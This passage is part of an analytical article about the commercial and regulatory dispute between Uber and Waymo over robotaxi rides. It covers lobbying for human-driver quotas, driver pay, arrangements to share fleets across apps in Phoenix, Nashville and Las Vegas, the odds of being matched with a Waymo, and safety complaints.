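In the August remarks, Khosrowshahi replied that he expects direct channels and aggregators to exist side by side, as they do in travel, food delivery and online shopping. He wrote that some robotaxi companies will build their own apps and still connect their cars to Uber to reach more people, pick up extra trips and keep their fleets busier. He added that besides a working driverless car, a robotaxi business needs dispatch, depots, charging, finance, insurance and good relations with regulators. Uber offers help with all of these.

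That list should appeal to a young company, but less to Waymo, which already runs its own service elsewhere. Uber can still offer Waymo extra trips, but Waymo would most want them when Uber has less need for its cars. In the evening peak, when Uber is short of vehicles, Waymo's own app might fill all of its cars. In quiet hours, Waymo would have spare cars, but Uber would also have spare drivers. Uber could still gain from using robotaxis then if they were cheaper than human drivers. That may be the basis of a lasting deal, though Waymo would be in the stronger position to negotiate it.

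Uber also offered evidence that it can compete where Waymo sells rides directly. Khosrowshahi wrote that Uber's market share in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix was higher in August 2026 than a year earlier, both across each city and inside the areas where robotaxis operate. If so, Waymo's growth there has not reduced Uber's share over the past year, and Uber still has riders that a robotaxi company might want.

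But he gave no figures, and a one-year rise can follow a larger fall. By the figures Donnelly relayed, Uber's market share in Waymo's part of San Francisco fell 11 percentage points after Waymo arrived. According to the same remarks, Uber had also used savings on insurance to lower prices, and Los Angeles and San Francisco were among the American markets where prices fell most. Cheaper rides could have caused Uber's recent gains there without any help from its robotaxi strategy, though they do not explain the gain in Phoenix as easily.

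Uber's remaining argument is that other companies will replace Waymo if it leaves anyway. Uber's executives have also asked lawmakers for rules that would make it harder for a robotaxi company to do without human drivers.

### The 85% proposal in New Jersey

In July, WIRED revealed that an Uber lobbyist had circulated the company's proposal that human drivers make at least 85% of the trips on any robotaxi platform in New Jersey, according to eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026).

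A platform would need 85 human-driven trips for every 15 by robotaxi. At Waymo's national volume of 500,000 trips a week, it would need human drivers for another 2.8 million. A company with only robotaxis would probably have to offer its cars through Uber or Lyft. Uber, however, could add robotaxis for years before reaching the 15% limit.

Uber's argument about peaks does not justify a figure as high as 85%. In the invented city, human drivers in the mixed network made 20% of the trips. An 85% rule would leave robotaxis only 4,500 trips a day, enough work for fewer than 100 cars, and human drivers would have to serve most of the steady demand that Uber says suits robotaxis best. Supporters would have to justify the rule as a way to protect drivers' work or to prevent one company from taking the market before others are ready.

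Uber's policy chief, Javi Correoso, told a council meeting in Washington, D.C., that one driverless car displaces about four drivers, according to The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules*. Uber also argued that a market with only robotaxis would give Waymo a monopoly. Correoso asked for a legal requirement that consumers be able to choose an Uber with a human driver. His request was milder than the New Jersey wording because a city could guarantee that choice without fixing anyone's share of trips.

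Waymo calls such rules unnecessary because its cars already operate alongside human-driven ride-hailing apps in several cities without them, according to *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026). In San Francisco, for example, people can choose a human driver by opening Uber. This addresses the demand for choice but not the worry about drivers' jobs. Greg Rogers of The Innovation Majority, a think tank, was harsher, calling Uber's plan an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning the use of regulation to benefit one company at others' expense.

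The New Jersey bill itself does not require any mix of human and robot drivers. The version that a Senate committee adopted on 11 May, New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026), would set up a three-year pilot. Before operating without a human driver, a company would have to drive 50,000 miles on the state's public roads with a person in the driver's seat and without a major incident for which its car was at fault. Each car would need cameras and two other kinds of sensor, which would effectively exclude Tesla's camera-only robotaxis, as Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) pointed out.

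Some of the bill's other restrictions would give Uber much of what it wants without a quota. Robotaxis in the pilot could not enter school or construction zones, and those working as taxis could use only designated highways. The state's transport commissioner would have to issue guidelines to keep them off the roads during extreme weather and power cuts. A company with only robotaxis would have to turn away many riders under these restrictions, while a mixed network could send human drivers.

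The Senate committee approved the bill unanimously, according to New Jersey Monitor's *Driverless cars get green light from NJ Senate panel* (2026). In June an Assembly committee passed its own version 4–0, with two abstentions, according to Trenton Journal's *New Jersey moves closer to driverless car testing*. Waymo's representative, Matthew Walsh, testified there in favour of robotaxis on safety grounds. By then the Senate bill had moved to the budget committee, and it was still pending in mid-July, without Uber's 85% language.

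### Permit fees and the fight in Washington, D.C.

The Financial Times' report that Waymo favoured high permit fees for new operators is harder to trace, because the summary in 凤凰网 did not say where Waymo wanted them. It probably does not refer to the New Jersey bill, which would let the state's transport department set the fee for applicants and would stop local governments from adding their own. The report fits a bill in Washington, D.C., much better. That bill would license driverless fleets and charge them steep permit fees, which critics say would shut out all but the largest companies, according to The Next Web. Waymo supports the bill and Uber opposes it.

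A flat fee is easier for a large company to bear. If a permit cost a hypothetical $1 million, an operator with 1,000 cars would pay $1,000 a car, while a newcomer with 50 would pay $20,000. High fees would leave Waymo with fewer competitors. But Waymo's support for the bill doesn't prove that it wanted the fees for that reason. It may have accepted them so that it could operate in the city at all.

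The Washington bill would also burden Waymo by limiting the number of robotaxis and charging operators 15 cents for every mile their cars travel, to discourage empty cars from circling. According to Ride AI, the money would go to public transport and retraining for workers, and supporters of robotaxis called the charge too steep. On the day of a council hearing in July, Mawakana publicly argued for Waymo's entry, writing that the company had driven more than 300,000 miles autonomously in the city and was ready to invest tens of millions of dollars and hire hundreds of people there. The council did not expect to vote before the autumn.

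Khosrowshahi told investors in August that Uber was "very much pro-AV" but that regulation sometimes had to slow down to last. He mentioned cars that mishandled school buses, emergency vehicles and power failures, which lawmakers have good reason to ask about. Uber would also benefit from the delay, and on the same call he spoke of having time to develop other suppliers. Manny Pastreich, president of a New York service workers' union, told the Financial Times that pressure from Uber and organised labour had helped delay the next stages of the robotaxi rollout, but he did not expect Uber's support to last.

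Waymo has responded by spending more on federal lobbying. It spent over $1 million from April to June, more than double what it spent a year earlier and close to Uber's total, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026).

### Drivers' pay in Atlanta

While Uber was arguing for drivers' jobs in New Jersey and Washington, drivers in Atlanta were complaining about the robotaxis on Uber's app. In August 2026 the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union said drivers had reported lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo's service began there, according to *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026). Liza Ramsey of the union acknowledged that it had collected no hard data. She relied on complaints from drivers, who shared screenshots of their earnings in a group chat.

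The previous autumn, before the union made its claim, Uber said that drivers in its robotaxi cities, such as Austin and Atlanta, earned more an hour than the American average. It added that it was too early to tell why, according to a Chinese summary of its third-quarter 2025 earnings call in Statement Dog's *優步 (UBER) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. This doesn't contradict the union, because drivers in Atlanta could have earned more than the average before Waymo arrived and still have lost income since. A useful comparison would follow the same drivers over time, alongside drivers in similar cities without robotaxis.

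Uber's executives have also suggested that robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta increased the total number of trips instead of taking them from human drivers, PYMNTS reported in February in *With 200 Million Monthly Users, Uber Readies for Autonomous Rides*. This is hard to reconcile with what Correoso told the council in Washington. If each robotaxi displaces four drivers, the roughly 200 Waymos in Atlanta would have displaced about 800. A former Uber executive told the Financial Times that "for AVs to scale, drivers have to lose." Uber conceded in its May policy paper that some drivers would lose their work, and said it favoured a long transition.

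In the invented city, drivers could be worse off even if their hourly pay did not fall. They would make all 30,000 daily trips without robotaxis, but only 6,000 in the mixed network, all within three hours in the evening. Those hours might pay well, and Eno expects drivers to complete more trips an hour in mixed networks, but anyone who needs a full day's income would have to find other work. If enough drivers quit, Uber would have too few for the evening peak, and its argument for the mixed network would fail.

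Some researchers have found that adding robotaxis to a fleet need not harm drivers and might even help them, depending on how the platform assigns trips, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Uber could, for example, send human drivers more daytime requests than would be cheapest, to keep them working until the evening. That would leave Waymo's cars idle for longer, and Waymo could offer them to riders through its own app.

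The union has asked for a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride, to pay for job training and other help for drivers who need new work. It also wants to ban robotaxis from picking up passengers at Atlanta's airport, a dependable source of fares. Uber doesn't currently send Waymos there, so the ban would protect trips that still go only to human drivers.

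## The case for selling through both kinds of app

A robotaxi company can sell rides through its own app and also offer its spare cars on another company's app. According to Uber's account in Transport Topics, Waymo will do this in Austin and Atlanta for at least some months in 2028. Waymo did the same with Uber in Phoenix from 2023 to 2026 and has done it with Lyft in Nashville since September 2026. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, began doing it with Uber in Las Vegas in November.

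Lyft makes the case most directly. Jeremy Bird, a Lyft executive vice president, said the company would hold itself accountable for "the utilization being high, regardless of what app it's on", according to Axios' *Why Lyft could be Waymo's ideal ride-hailing partner* (2026). On this view, an expensive car should pick up any nearby rider who needs one, and Waymo can still deal directly with riders who prefer its own app.

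### Which trips a company would pass on

The hypothetical city from Uber's argument about peaks had 1,000 ride requests an hour for most of the day and 3,000 an hour for three hours in the evening. Each car could make two trips an hour. Suppose a robotaxi company has 400 cars there, and 40% of the city's requests come through its own app and the rest through an aggregator.

| Invented city, per hour | Quiet hours | Evening peak |
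|---|---|---|
| Requests on the robotaxi company's app | 400 | 1,200 |
| Trips its 400 cars make for those riders | 400 | 800 |
| Trips it can offer the aggregator | 400 | 0 |
| Requests on the aggregator's app | 600 | 1,800 |
| Human drivers the aggregator needs without robotaxis | 300 | 900 |
| Human drivers it needs with the spare robotaxis | 100 | 900 |

If the company sells rides only through its own app, half of its cars are idle in the quiet hours and each car averages 27 trips a day. Passing the spare cars to the aggregator raises the average to 48. In the evening, the company's own riders request more trips than its cars can make, so it has no spare cars to pass on.

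The company could still turn away some of its own riders in the evening to serve the aggregator's, but it would usually earn less. Suppose a rider pays $15 on either app, the aggregator keeps $3 of the fares it brings in, and each trip costs $4 to run. The company then makes $11 on a trip from its own app and $8 on one from the aggregator. When the aggregator has a rider for a free car, the company can take that trip or wait for one of its own riders. Waiting is worth $11 multiplied by the chance that one turns up in time, so the aggregator's trip is better if that chance is below 8/11, or about 73%. The chance might be 20% early in the morning, which makes waiting worth $2.20, and 95% on a Saturday evening, which makes it worth $10.45.

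A ride's value depends on location as well as the hour. A request around the corner on the aggregator's app can be worth more than one 15 minutes away on the company's own app, because the car earns nothing on the drive to the pickup. A trip that ends downtown just before the evening rush is also worth more than one that ends at the edge of the service area.

Higher fares on the aggregator could also change the answer. If the aggregator raised its evening fares enough to pay the company $16 a trip, the company would make $12, more than it could from a guaranteed booking at $15 on its own app. It would then reserve its cars for its own app during the busiest hours only if its own fares rose too, or if it valued its riders for more than a single fare. Waymo probably does, because members of Waymo Premier pay for priority, which is worth most when cars are scarce, and riders who keep finding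 no car available may start opening another app first.

### What the aggregator would be left with

An aggregator has good reason to object to this division. In the invented city, it needs 900 human drivers in the evening whether or not it gets the spare robotaxis. The robotaxis replace drivers only in the quiet hours, when robotaxis take two-thirds of the trips. The aggregator would still have to attract all 900 evening drivers after giving robotaxis much of the work that supports those drivers during the rest of the day.

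The aggregator would get something in return, since it would gain some of the evening riders the robotaxi company couldn't serve, probably at high fares. But it would need even more drivers to carry them. It would also be introducing its customers to a competitor whose app they could install after a good ride.

A contract can deal with part of this problem. The robotaxi company can agree to reserve cars for the aggregator at all hours, as Waymo did for Uber in Phoenix, or to pay the aggregator for work that doesn't depend on which app the rider used, as Waymo does with Lyft in Nashville.

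### A dozen cars in Phoenix

Waymo started selling rides through its own app in Phoenix in 2020, three years before it also offered them through Uber. When Uber's customers got their first Waymo rides in October 2023, Waymo was already providing more than 10,000 trips a week in the area. Uber had a fixed number of Waymos, which it used for both passengers and food deliveries.

That number stayed very small. The program reached "just over a dozen vehicles", according to an Uber spokesperson's statement in Reuters' *Uber, Waymo end robotaxi partnership in Phoenix* (2026). Waymo's service area covered more than 225 square miles at the start, so even at its largest the program had about one car for every 17 square miles. Most people who requested an UberX in Phoenix can't have had much chance of getting a Waymo.

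The food deliveries ended in May 2025 and the passenger rides a year later, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber and Waymo End Robotaxi Deal in Phoenix* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's reporting. Neither company announced the end of the deal. The Next Web reported that they confirmed it in late June, after riders noticed that Waymo's cars were missing from Uber's app.

Neither company gave a clear reason for ending the pilot. In a statement quoted by EVwire, Uber said it had always meant the deployment to be limited and that what it learned had helped it "quickly scale Austin and Atlanta". Waymo called it "a productive pilot that paved the way for future expansions and partnerships", according to Quartz (2026). The Next Web suggested that such a small pilot had become hard to justify when Waymo was opening in around 20 new cities in a year. Uber was also preparing to replace Waymo's robotaxis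 in Phoenix with another company's.

A shortage of riders is an unlikely explanation. Waymo's count of "hundreds of thousands" of trips with Uber means at least 200,000. At 200,000 trips, 13 cars running for the whole period would each have made about 16 trips a day, close to the average of 18 across Waymo's fleet in late 2026. At 300,000 trips, the average would be about 25. Uber probably had fewer than 13 cars for some of that time, which would raise these averages, but the total may include food deliveries, which would mean fewer rides per car.

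The pilot showed that Waymo could run its own app and supply Uber in the same city for two and a half years. But because Waymo reserved particular cars for Uber, the pilot could not test the main attraction of using two apps, which is moving cars between them as demand changes. A dozen cars were also too few to noticeably affect Uber's waiting times or its drivers' hours, or to show how many Uber customers would switch to Waymo's app after trying a Waymo.

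For the same reason, the end of the pilot is weak evidence about Austin and Atlanta. Uber lost very little when the Phoenix cars left its app, and Waymo gained very little by getting them back, but in Austin all of the roughly 300 Waymos take bookings through Uber. Still, Phoenix is the one place where Waymo had both its own app and a deal with Uber, and the companies chose not to keep both. Anyone who expects them to keep both in Austin after May 2028 has to explain why they would choose differently there.

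### Deliveries and public transport

The cars from the pilot rejoined Waymo's Phoenix fleet, which also works for DoorDash and Via. DoorDash competes with Uber in food delivery, and Via runs on-demand public transport for cities. Both agreements date from 2025, the year Waymo stopped carrying food for Uber, so Waymo was evidently still interested in deliveries.

DoorDash and Via bring their own customers, as Uber does. Waymo accepts this for meals and public transport but wants a direct relationship with people taking ordinary rides. The difference makes sense, because someone ordering dinner is choosing a restaurant and may not care what kind of vehicle brings the food. Waymo can take the extra work without helping a rival taxi service keep its customers. But deliveries won't necessarily fill the quietest hours, since many people order dinner when others want a ride.

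### Zoox on Uber in Las Vegas

Zoox agreed in March 2026 to offer its robotaxis, which have no steering wheel or pedals, on Uber. It was Zoox's first deal with an outside platform, and the company planned to start in Las Vegas that summer, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Strikes Deal With Amazon’s Zoox to Offer Robotaxi Rides* (2026). The service did not begin until 16 November. It covers parts of the city including the Strip, downtown and the Arts District, and riders pay nothing extra for a Zoox, according to Kommersant's *Uber запустил поездки на роботакси Amazon без руля и педалей* (2026).

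As with Waymos in Austin, Uber's customers in Las Vegas can't specifically order a Zoox, but they can still book one through Zoox's own app. Zoox and Uber planned to sell rides through both apps in Los Angeles too, but had not started by November. Zoox expected to carry employees and their friends and families there before the end of 2026, then open to paying customers and appear on Uber in 2027, according to Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026).

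Uber and Zoox have not disclosed how they divide the fares, or whether Zoox has to supply a minimum number of cars at busy times. If the contract has no minimum, Uber has no protection against getting Zoox's cars only when it needs them least. Uber also doesn't maintain or service Zoox's cars in Las Vegas, so it can't earn money from looking after them when they carry Zoox's own riders.

Zoox has less reason than Waymo to hold cars back from Uber, at least for now. It is trying to catch up with Waymo and Tesla, and Uber's customers are useful to it at any hour if its own app can't yet fill its cars. That would change if the Zoox app became popular. But Zoox and Uber also have a multi-year deal in Las Vegas with the hotel and casino operator MGM Resorts. The three companies are working on pickup points and signs at MGM's resorts, where visitors can easily struggle to find the right door. Good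 pickup points would be valuable to Zoox whichever app its passengers used, and it might not want to risk losing them by falling out with Uber.

### One fleet for two apps in Nashville

Waymo opened in Nashville with its own app. It invited its first public riders in April, over 60 square miles, and opened the service to everyone in June, by which time it had carried tens of thousands of people from its waiting list (Waymo, 2026). Lyft's customers could not get a Waymo until 9 September, so Waymo had five months to win its own customers before it shared any cars. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo launched through Uber first, and by 2028 many people there will have been riding in Waymos through Uber for almost three years.

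In Nashville, Waymo and Lyft each take bookings on their own app. Waymo owns the cars and is responsible for how they drive. Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive cleans, charges and repairs the whole fleet, including cars whose passengers booked through Waymo. The Next Web's *Waymo robotaxis go live on the Lyft app in Nashville* reported that Flexdrive planned to open an 80,000-square-foot depot in October with more than 70 full-time jobs. Axios reported that the depot would service hundreds of Waymos.

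In Nashville, the two apps share the same cars, unlike in Phoenix. *Lyft riders in Nashville can now be matched with Waymo robotaxis* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that a Waymo can carry someone who booked on Waymo's app and pick up a Lyft customer on its next trip. Bird said the choice between apps depends on factors including location, distance and the supply of cars. That fits the reasoning about the nearest rider, but neither company has published what happens when a Waymo customer and a Lyft customer want the same car.

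The original announcement suggests that Waymo has more control than Lyft. Lyft (2025) wrote that the system "enables Waymo to make its vehicles available" for rides on Lyft's network, which implies that Waymo decides how many to offer. Lyft would then face the aggregator's usual problem of having plenty of Waymos on a Tuesday morning and few on a Saturday night, when Nashville's bars and music venues are busiest.

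The way Waymo pays Lyft makes this less serious. *Lyft accélère le déploiement des robotaxis Waymo* (Tessier, 2026) reports that Lyft earns money from rides booked on its app and also receives fees tied to the availability of the cars that Flexdrive maintains. If Waymo used every car for its own customers on a Saturday night, Lyft would earn nothing from those rides but would still be paid for having the cars clean, charged and ready. Lyft also benefits when Waymo's own app grows, because a larger fleet needs more servicing.

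The fees protect Lyft's income, but they don't put more Waymos on its app at busy times. Lyft would still need enough human drivers for Saturday night, even though those drivers would have lost some daytime work. Lyft would also have to keep its depot contract, but Waymo already uses other companies, including Avis, Avomo and Moove, to look after its cars elsewhere.

So far the results have been good enough for the companies to expand. Lyft's chief financial officer, Michael Brous, said in early November that the number of Waymos in Nashville would grow significantly by the end of the year, and Tessier reported that airport trips should follow soon. But the shared service was only two months old then, and the companies had not published how many trips came through each app.

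Waymo and Uber could adopt the same arrangement in Austin and Atlanta. Uber already manages the depots there, so Waymo could pay it to keep the cars available, and both apps could draw on one fleet. But Waymo might be warier of Uber than of Lyft, which Axios described as less of a competitive threat to Waymo and more willing to work behind the scenes. Uber wants to be the app people open when they need a ride, but under a deal like Nashville's it would earn part of its money by cleaning and charging cars for people who booked through Waymo's app.

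## Who made a Waymo ride on Uber uncertain

Mawakana complained that riders could not count on getting a Waymo, but Uber says Waymo wanted the service to work that way. The companies also blame each other for dirty cars, bad routes and unsafe driving.

### From request to offer

To qualify for a Waymo, a trip must first stay inside the area on Uber's service maps and away from the airport. Larger, shared and premium rides don't qualify, according to Uber's *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026), a page dated the day Waymo's notice became public. A Waymo holds up to four passengers, so larger groups always get a human driver.

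The rider's preference setting takes four taps to find and turn on, and Uber's pages differ about what it does. On its general help page, Uber tells riders that the setting increases their chances of getting a Waymo. A Waymo spokesperson described it the same way before the service began, according to Axios' *Waymo and Uber will bring robotaxis to Austin and Atlanta* (2024). But on the July 2026 page, Uber wrote that riders will "need to opt in and accept the match", and its page for Austin addresses people who have already opted in.

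If the setting only raises a rider's chance of getting a Waymo, Uber still introduces Waymo to people who just wanted an UberX, which is one of the better reasons for Waymo to be on the app. If riders must turn the setting on to get a Waymo, those people never see an offer. When the Austin service opened, Uber used "opt in" to mean accepting a Waymo once the offer appeared, so the newer wording may be imprecise and the rules may not have changed.

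Uber's software then looks for a car. Uber doesn't explain on its help pages how the software chooses between a nearby Waymo and a nearby human driver, or how much the setting affects that choice. If it picks a Waymo, a rider who declines or doesn't respond gets a human driver at the same price. Someone who requests a ride and puts their phone away can miss a Waymo they would have liked. Others have practical reasons to decline. For example, Uber asks riders to leave pets at home, and parents have to bring and fit their own seat for a child under eight.

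### The odds for one rider

Uber's pages don't list the odds of getting a Waymo, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 60% of a person's requests are eligible for a Waymo, and that a quarter of the eligible requests get one. The chance of getting a Waymo on any request is then 0.60 × 0.25, or 15%. If requests are independent of each other, a person who takes ten rides has about a 20% chance of never getting a Waymo, and a person whose trips to and from a restaurant are both eligible has a one in sixteen chance of getting one both ways.

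A rider can check in advance, from the map and the list of ride types, whether a trip is among the 60% of requests Waymo can serve, but can't predict whether Uber will match them with a Waymo. Waymo's own app would remove the uncertainty about the match for anyone willing to wait for a free car. If the app covered the same trips, it couldn't serve the other 40% of requests, which Uber fills with human drivers.

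The preference setting can't improve everyone's odds of getting a Waymo, because it adds no cars. Suppose there are enough Waymos to serve a quarter of eligible requests, and Uber sends them all to riders who have turned the setting on. If those riders make half of the eligible requests, they get a Waymo for half of their requests and everyone else gets none. If all riders turned the setting on, their odds would return to one in four.

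### Why there is no Waymo-only option

Uber told Bloomberg in November that the decision to leave out a filter for requesting an autonomous vehicle "originated entirely from Waymo", according to Ubergizmo's paraphrase. Ubergizmo may have added the word "entirely", and its article includes no answer from Waymo. In the remarks that Slashdot reprinted, Mawakana blamed the uncertainty on partnering and did not say who had designed the matching.

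Uber's app lets riders in Abu Dhabi ask for a robotaxi directly, which riders in Austin can't do. In Abu Dhabi, where Uber offers robotaxis from the Chinese company WeRide, riders can select "Autonomous" from the menu of ride types, according to Uber. The option is available only in some areas and at some times, and some of the cars have a specialist on board. Engadget reported that selecting it "doesn't guarantee a driverless vehicle".

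Uber's practice elsewhere in the United States makes its account less convincing. In Las Vegas, Uber tells riders to turn on the same setting to improve their chances of getting a car from Motional, another robotaxi developer. In Dallas, Uber announced that riders "may be matched" with a robotaxi from Avride and could switch to an ordinary car. Uber also matches riders with Zoox's cars by chance. Waymo presumably had no say in these arrangements, so matching by chance may be Uber's usual approach, which Waymo merely accepted. However, each supplier may have turned down a separate option for its own reasons.

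The companies' interests also suggest that Uber was responsible. An aggregator does better when riders don't care whose car arrives, and with a Waymo button, riders would get used to requesting one supplier by name. Waymo would normally want that habit to form, but in 2024 it had a practical reason to refuse a button, because it was about to start with very few cars. Nearly four months after the Austin service opened, the fleet there had only about 100 Waymos, according to Fortune (2025). With so few cars, a Waymo-only option would often have shown a long wait or no car, and Waymo would have looked unreliable in a new city.

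Waymo knew about the design before agreeing to use it in Austin and Atlanta, whoever proposed it. In October 2023, Waymo announced that Uber's customers in Phoenix could confirm a Waymo "if matched to one". Its spokesperson explained the preference setting to Axios on the day the companies announced the two new cities. It is therefore hard to argue that Uber imposed the uncertainty on Waymo.

It doesn't prove Uber's stronger claim, however. Nobody has published a document showing that Uber offered a Waymo-only option, that Waymo rejected it, or why Waymo would have done so. It is also unclear from the reported answer whether Uber would add the option now if Waymo asked. Waymo's Austin fleet has grown from about 100 cars to about 300 since the summer of 2025, so the earlier decision might no longer make sense.

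### How much farther a Waymo has to come

A Waymo-only option would have a drawback, because the nearest Waymo is usually farther away than the nearest car of any kind. Suppose available cars are spread at random, with an average of *D* per square mile. The chance that no car is within *r* miles of the rider is e^(−π*D r*²), so the average distance to the nearest car is 1/(2√*D*) miles. With a quarter as many cars, the nearest one is twice as far away on average, and with a ninth as many, it is three times as far.

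The table applies this to an invented city where one in nine free cars is a Waymo, both when free cars are plentiful and when they are scarce. It assumes that cars travel in a straight line at 15 miles an hour.

| Invented city | Many free cars | Few free cars |
|---|---|---|
| Free cars per square mile | 9 | 0.9 |
| Free Waymos per square mile | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average distance to nearest car | 0.17 miles | 0.53 miles |
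| Average distance to nearest Waymo | 0.5 miles | 1.6 miles |
| Drive to rider, nearest car | 40 seconds | 2.1 minutes |
| Drive to rider, nearest Waymo | 2 minutes | 6.3 minutes |

The ratio is three to one in both columns, but insisting on a Waymo adds just over a minute when cars are plentiful and over four minutes when they are scarce. Many riders would accept an extra minute, but the longer delay would come when they were already having trouble finding a car.

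The longer drives would hurt Waymo too, because each car would complete fewer trips. Suppose each paid trip takes 20 minutes and another rider is always waiting. In the right-hand column, a Waymo that picks up only riders for whom it is the nearest car can complete about 2.7 trips an hour. If it has to drive 6.3 minutes to each rider, it completes about 2.3. Waymo could recover some of the lost revenue by charging more for a guaranteed robotaxi, but Uber's current policy of equal prices doesn't allow that.

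Uber could also make riders much more likely to get a Waymo without guaranteeing one. Suppose that, for riders who have turned on the setting, Uber sends the nearest Waymo whenever it is no more than *k* times as far away as the nearest car of any kind. If Waymos make up a share *p* of the free cars, the chance of getting one is 1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*(*k*² − 1)). If one free car in nine is a Waymo, sending the nearest car every time gives a one-in-nine chance of getting one. Accepting a Waymo up to twice as far away raises the chance to one in three, and up to three times as far away, to just over half. This calculation leaves out competition between riders for the same Waymo, so the real gain would be smaller when many people had the setting on.

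### Waymo's own app has the same distance problem

Waymo's own app can send only the nearest free Waymo. In the invented city, that car is three times as far away as Uber's nearest car, the same distance as with a Waymo-only button on Uber.

A larger fleet shortens the distance to the nearest free car only slowly. To halve it, Waymo would need four times as many free cars in the same area, and so far it has also been enlarging its service areas. The Austin fleet grew from about 100 cars in June 2025 to 200 that December, according to Axios' *Uber launches autonomous vehicles in Dallas* (2025), and then to about 300 in 2026. Over roughly the same period, the service area grew from about 40 square miles to about 150, so the number of cars per square mile fell from around 2.5 to 2. If every car were free and the cars were spread at random, the average distance to the nearest Waymo would have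 risen slightly, from 0.32 to 0.35 miles.

Real distances are longer because many of the cars are carrying passengers or charging, and because streets aren't straight. But Waymos are concentrated where people want rides, which shortens the distance for most customers. Even so, the growth in Austin seems to have mainly made more trips eligible rather than brought a Waymo closer to each rider.

In 2028 the average distance to the nearest available Waymo will also depend on which cars serve which app. If Waymo and Uber split today's fleet in half, that distance would rise by 41% on both apps. If both apps could use all of the cars, as in Nashville, it would not rise. If Waymo also doubled the fleet, it would fall by 29%.

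### Cleaning and routing

Uber reportedly answered Waymo's complaints about cleanliness and routing by saying that its deployment had been limited, which addresses neither complaint. Vimal, who relayed the exchange, gives no figures for how often cars were dirty or badly routed. Uber's depots have to clean the cars, but Waymo should have some evidence about the dirt, since Uber tells riders that the cameras inside the cars help Waymo make sure they are clean.

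If Waymo wants different cleaners in Austin, it needs a different depot contract, which it could ask for with or without its own app. The app would help in a smaller way, because customers would complain about dirty cars to Waymo rather than rate the ride in Uber's app.

The companies disagree more sharply about the cars in the Atlanta cul-de-sac in May 2026. The Next Web, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, described dozens of empty Waymos circling there and listed the incident among Uber's grievances against Waymo. Waymo and the Financial Times' unnamed sources both blamed Uber's routing. If those sources were close to Waymo, both accounts gave Waymo's side.

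Both companies could be partly right. Uber's system may have sent too many cars to wait on one small street, while Waymo's software kept driving them around it. Most human drivers who found a dead end full of circling cars would have gone elsewhere. To fully explain the failure, the companies would have to publish the instructions Uber sent and how Waymo's software was allowed to respond to them.

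Waymo could end this kind of argument by deciding where its empty cars wait. Having its own app would give it a reason to do so, but taking bookings and positioning empty cars are separate jobs. If one fleet served both apps, the companies would still need to agree on who positioned the cars between trips. Waymo might position them better than Uber, but the reports on Atlanta don't show that it would.

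### Floods and sudden withdrawals

Uber complains that Waymo's cars suddenly become unavailable in bad weather, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Waymo may end Uber robotaxi alliance, FT reports*. The Next Web reported that Uber also objected to robotaxis driving into flooded roads despite a software recall. These complaints are in tension. If Waymo's cars might drive into floodwater, it is cautious to take them off the road in heavy rain, and Uber can hardly object to the caution itself.

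Uber can reasonably object to the lack of notice. At Waymo's national average of about 18 trips a day per car, 300 cars in Austin would make roughly 225 trips an hour. If the cars all stopped at once, those requests would go to human drivers just as rain made more people want a ride. With a few hours' warning, Uber could offer drivers more money to work that evening. The published accounts don't include Waymo's response, so it's unclear how much warning Waymo gives or could give.

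Riders using Waymo's own app would be worse off in bad weather, because the app would have no human drivers to send. They could switch to Uber, but everyone else who had been relying on Waymo would be switching too.

### School buses and Waymo's crash record

The most serious complaint concerns children. In December 2025, according to Vimal, Uber contacted Waymo about incidents involving school buses in Austin. Uber said it had learned of them from the media rather than from Waymo, and accused Waymo of not being forthcoming about safety problems. Transport Topics reported that Waymo did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the day the dispute became public, and neither its article nor The Next Web's contains an answer to that accusation.

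Uber's executives have also publicly criticised Waymo's driving. In April 2026 Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli, posted a video on X of a Waymo overtaking a bus in the wrong lane and trying to squeeze between it and his own vehicle. He called himself a "big fan of AVs" but added, "perception ≠ judgment", meaning a car can detect everything around it and still make a poor decision. 中财网's *Waymo拟结束Uber自动驾驶出租车合作* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times' report, treated the video as a sign of growing tension between the companies. It also mentioned that Uber's chief executive had indirectly criticised, on an earnings call, how Waymo's cars behaved around schools and in emergencies.

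Neppalli's video came from San Francisco, where Waymo takes its own bookings, so Uber's app had nothing to do with what the car did. The video shows that having its own app doesn't protect Waymo from this kind of mistake. One video can't show how often Waymo's cars drive like that, though, and Neppalli works for a competitor.

Uber describes Waymo's safety more favourably to its own customers. On its help page for Waymo rides, it tells them that Waymo is already improving road safety in its cities and that every autonomous vehicle on Uber must meet Uber's safety guidelines. Uber has kept the cars on its app throughout the dispute, either because it considers them safe enough despite the complaints or because it thinks the contract leaves it little choice.

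Waymo responds to doubts about its driving with a comparison it compiles and publishes itself, in which its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. This is better evidence of overall danger than a list of incidents because it includes the miles driven without incident. But it can't be used to rebut the complaint about school buses, because a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count, even if a child was about to step into the road.

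As an invented example, suppose human drivers would have 20 injury crashes over a certain distance, while robotaxis would have five and also pass 20 stopped school buses without hitting anyone. The robotaxis would have 75% fewer injury crashes, but Uber would still be right to demand that Waymo fix the school bus problem. The 20 violations wouldn't show that robotaxis are worse than people around school buses unless someone also counted how often human drivers pass stopped buses on the same roads.

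Waymo's software will drive the same way whichever app a passenger uses, so selling rides directly won't correct its mistakes with buses or floodwater. But it may change how much pressure Waymo faces to correct them. Uber has commercial reasons to criticise Waymo, but it also has a reason to ask for explanations because its customers are in the cars. On Waymo's own app, passengers' reports would go only to Waymo.

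## Whether a shared app keeps robotaxis busier

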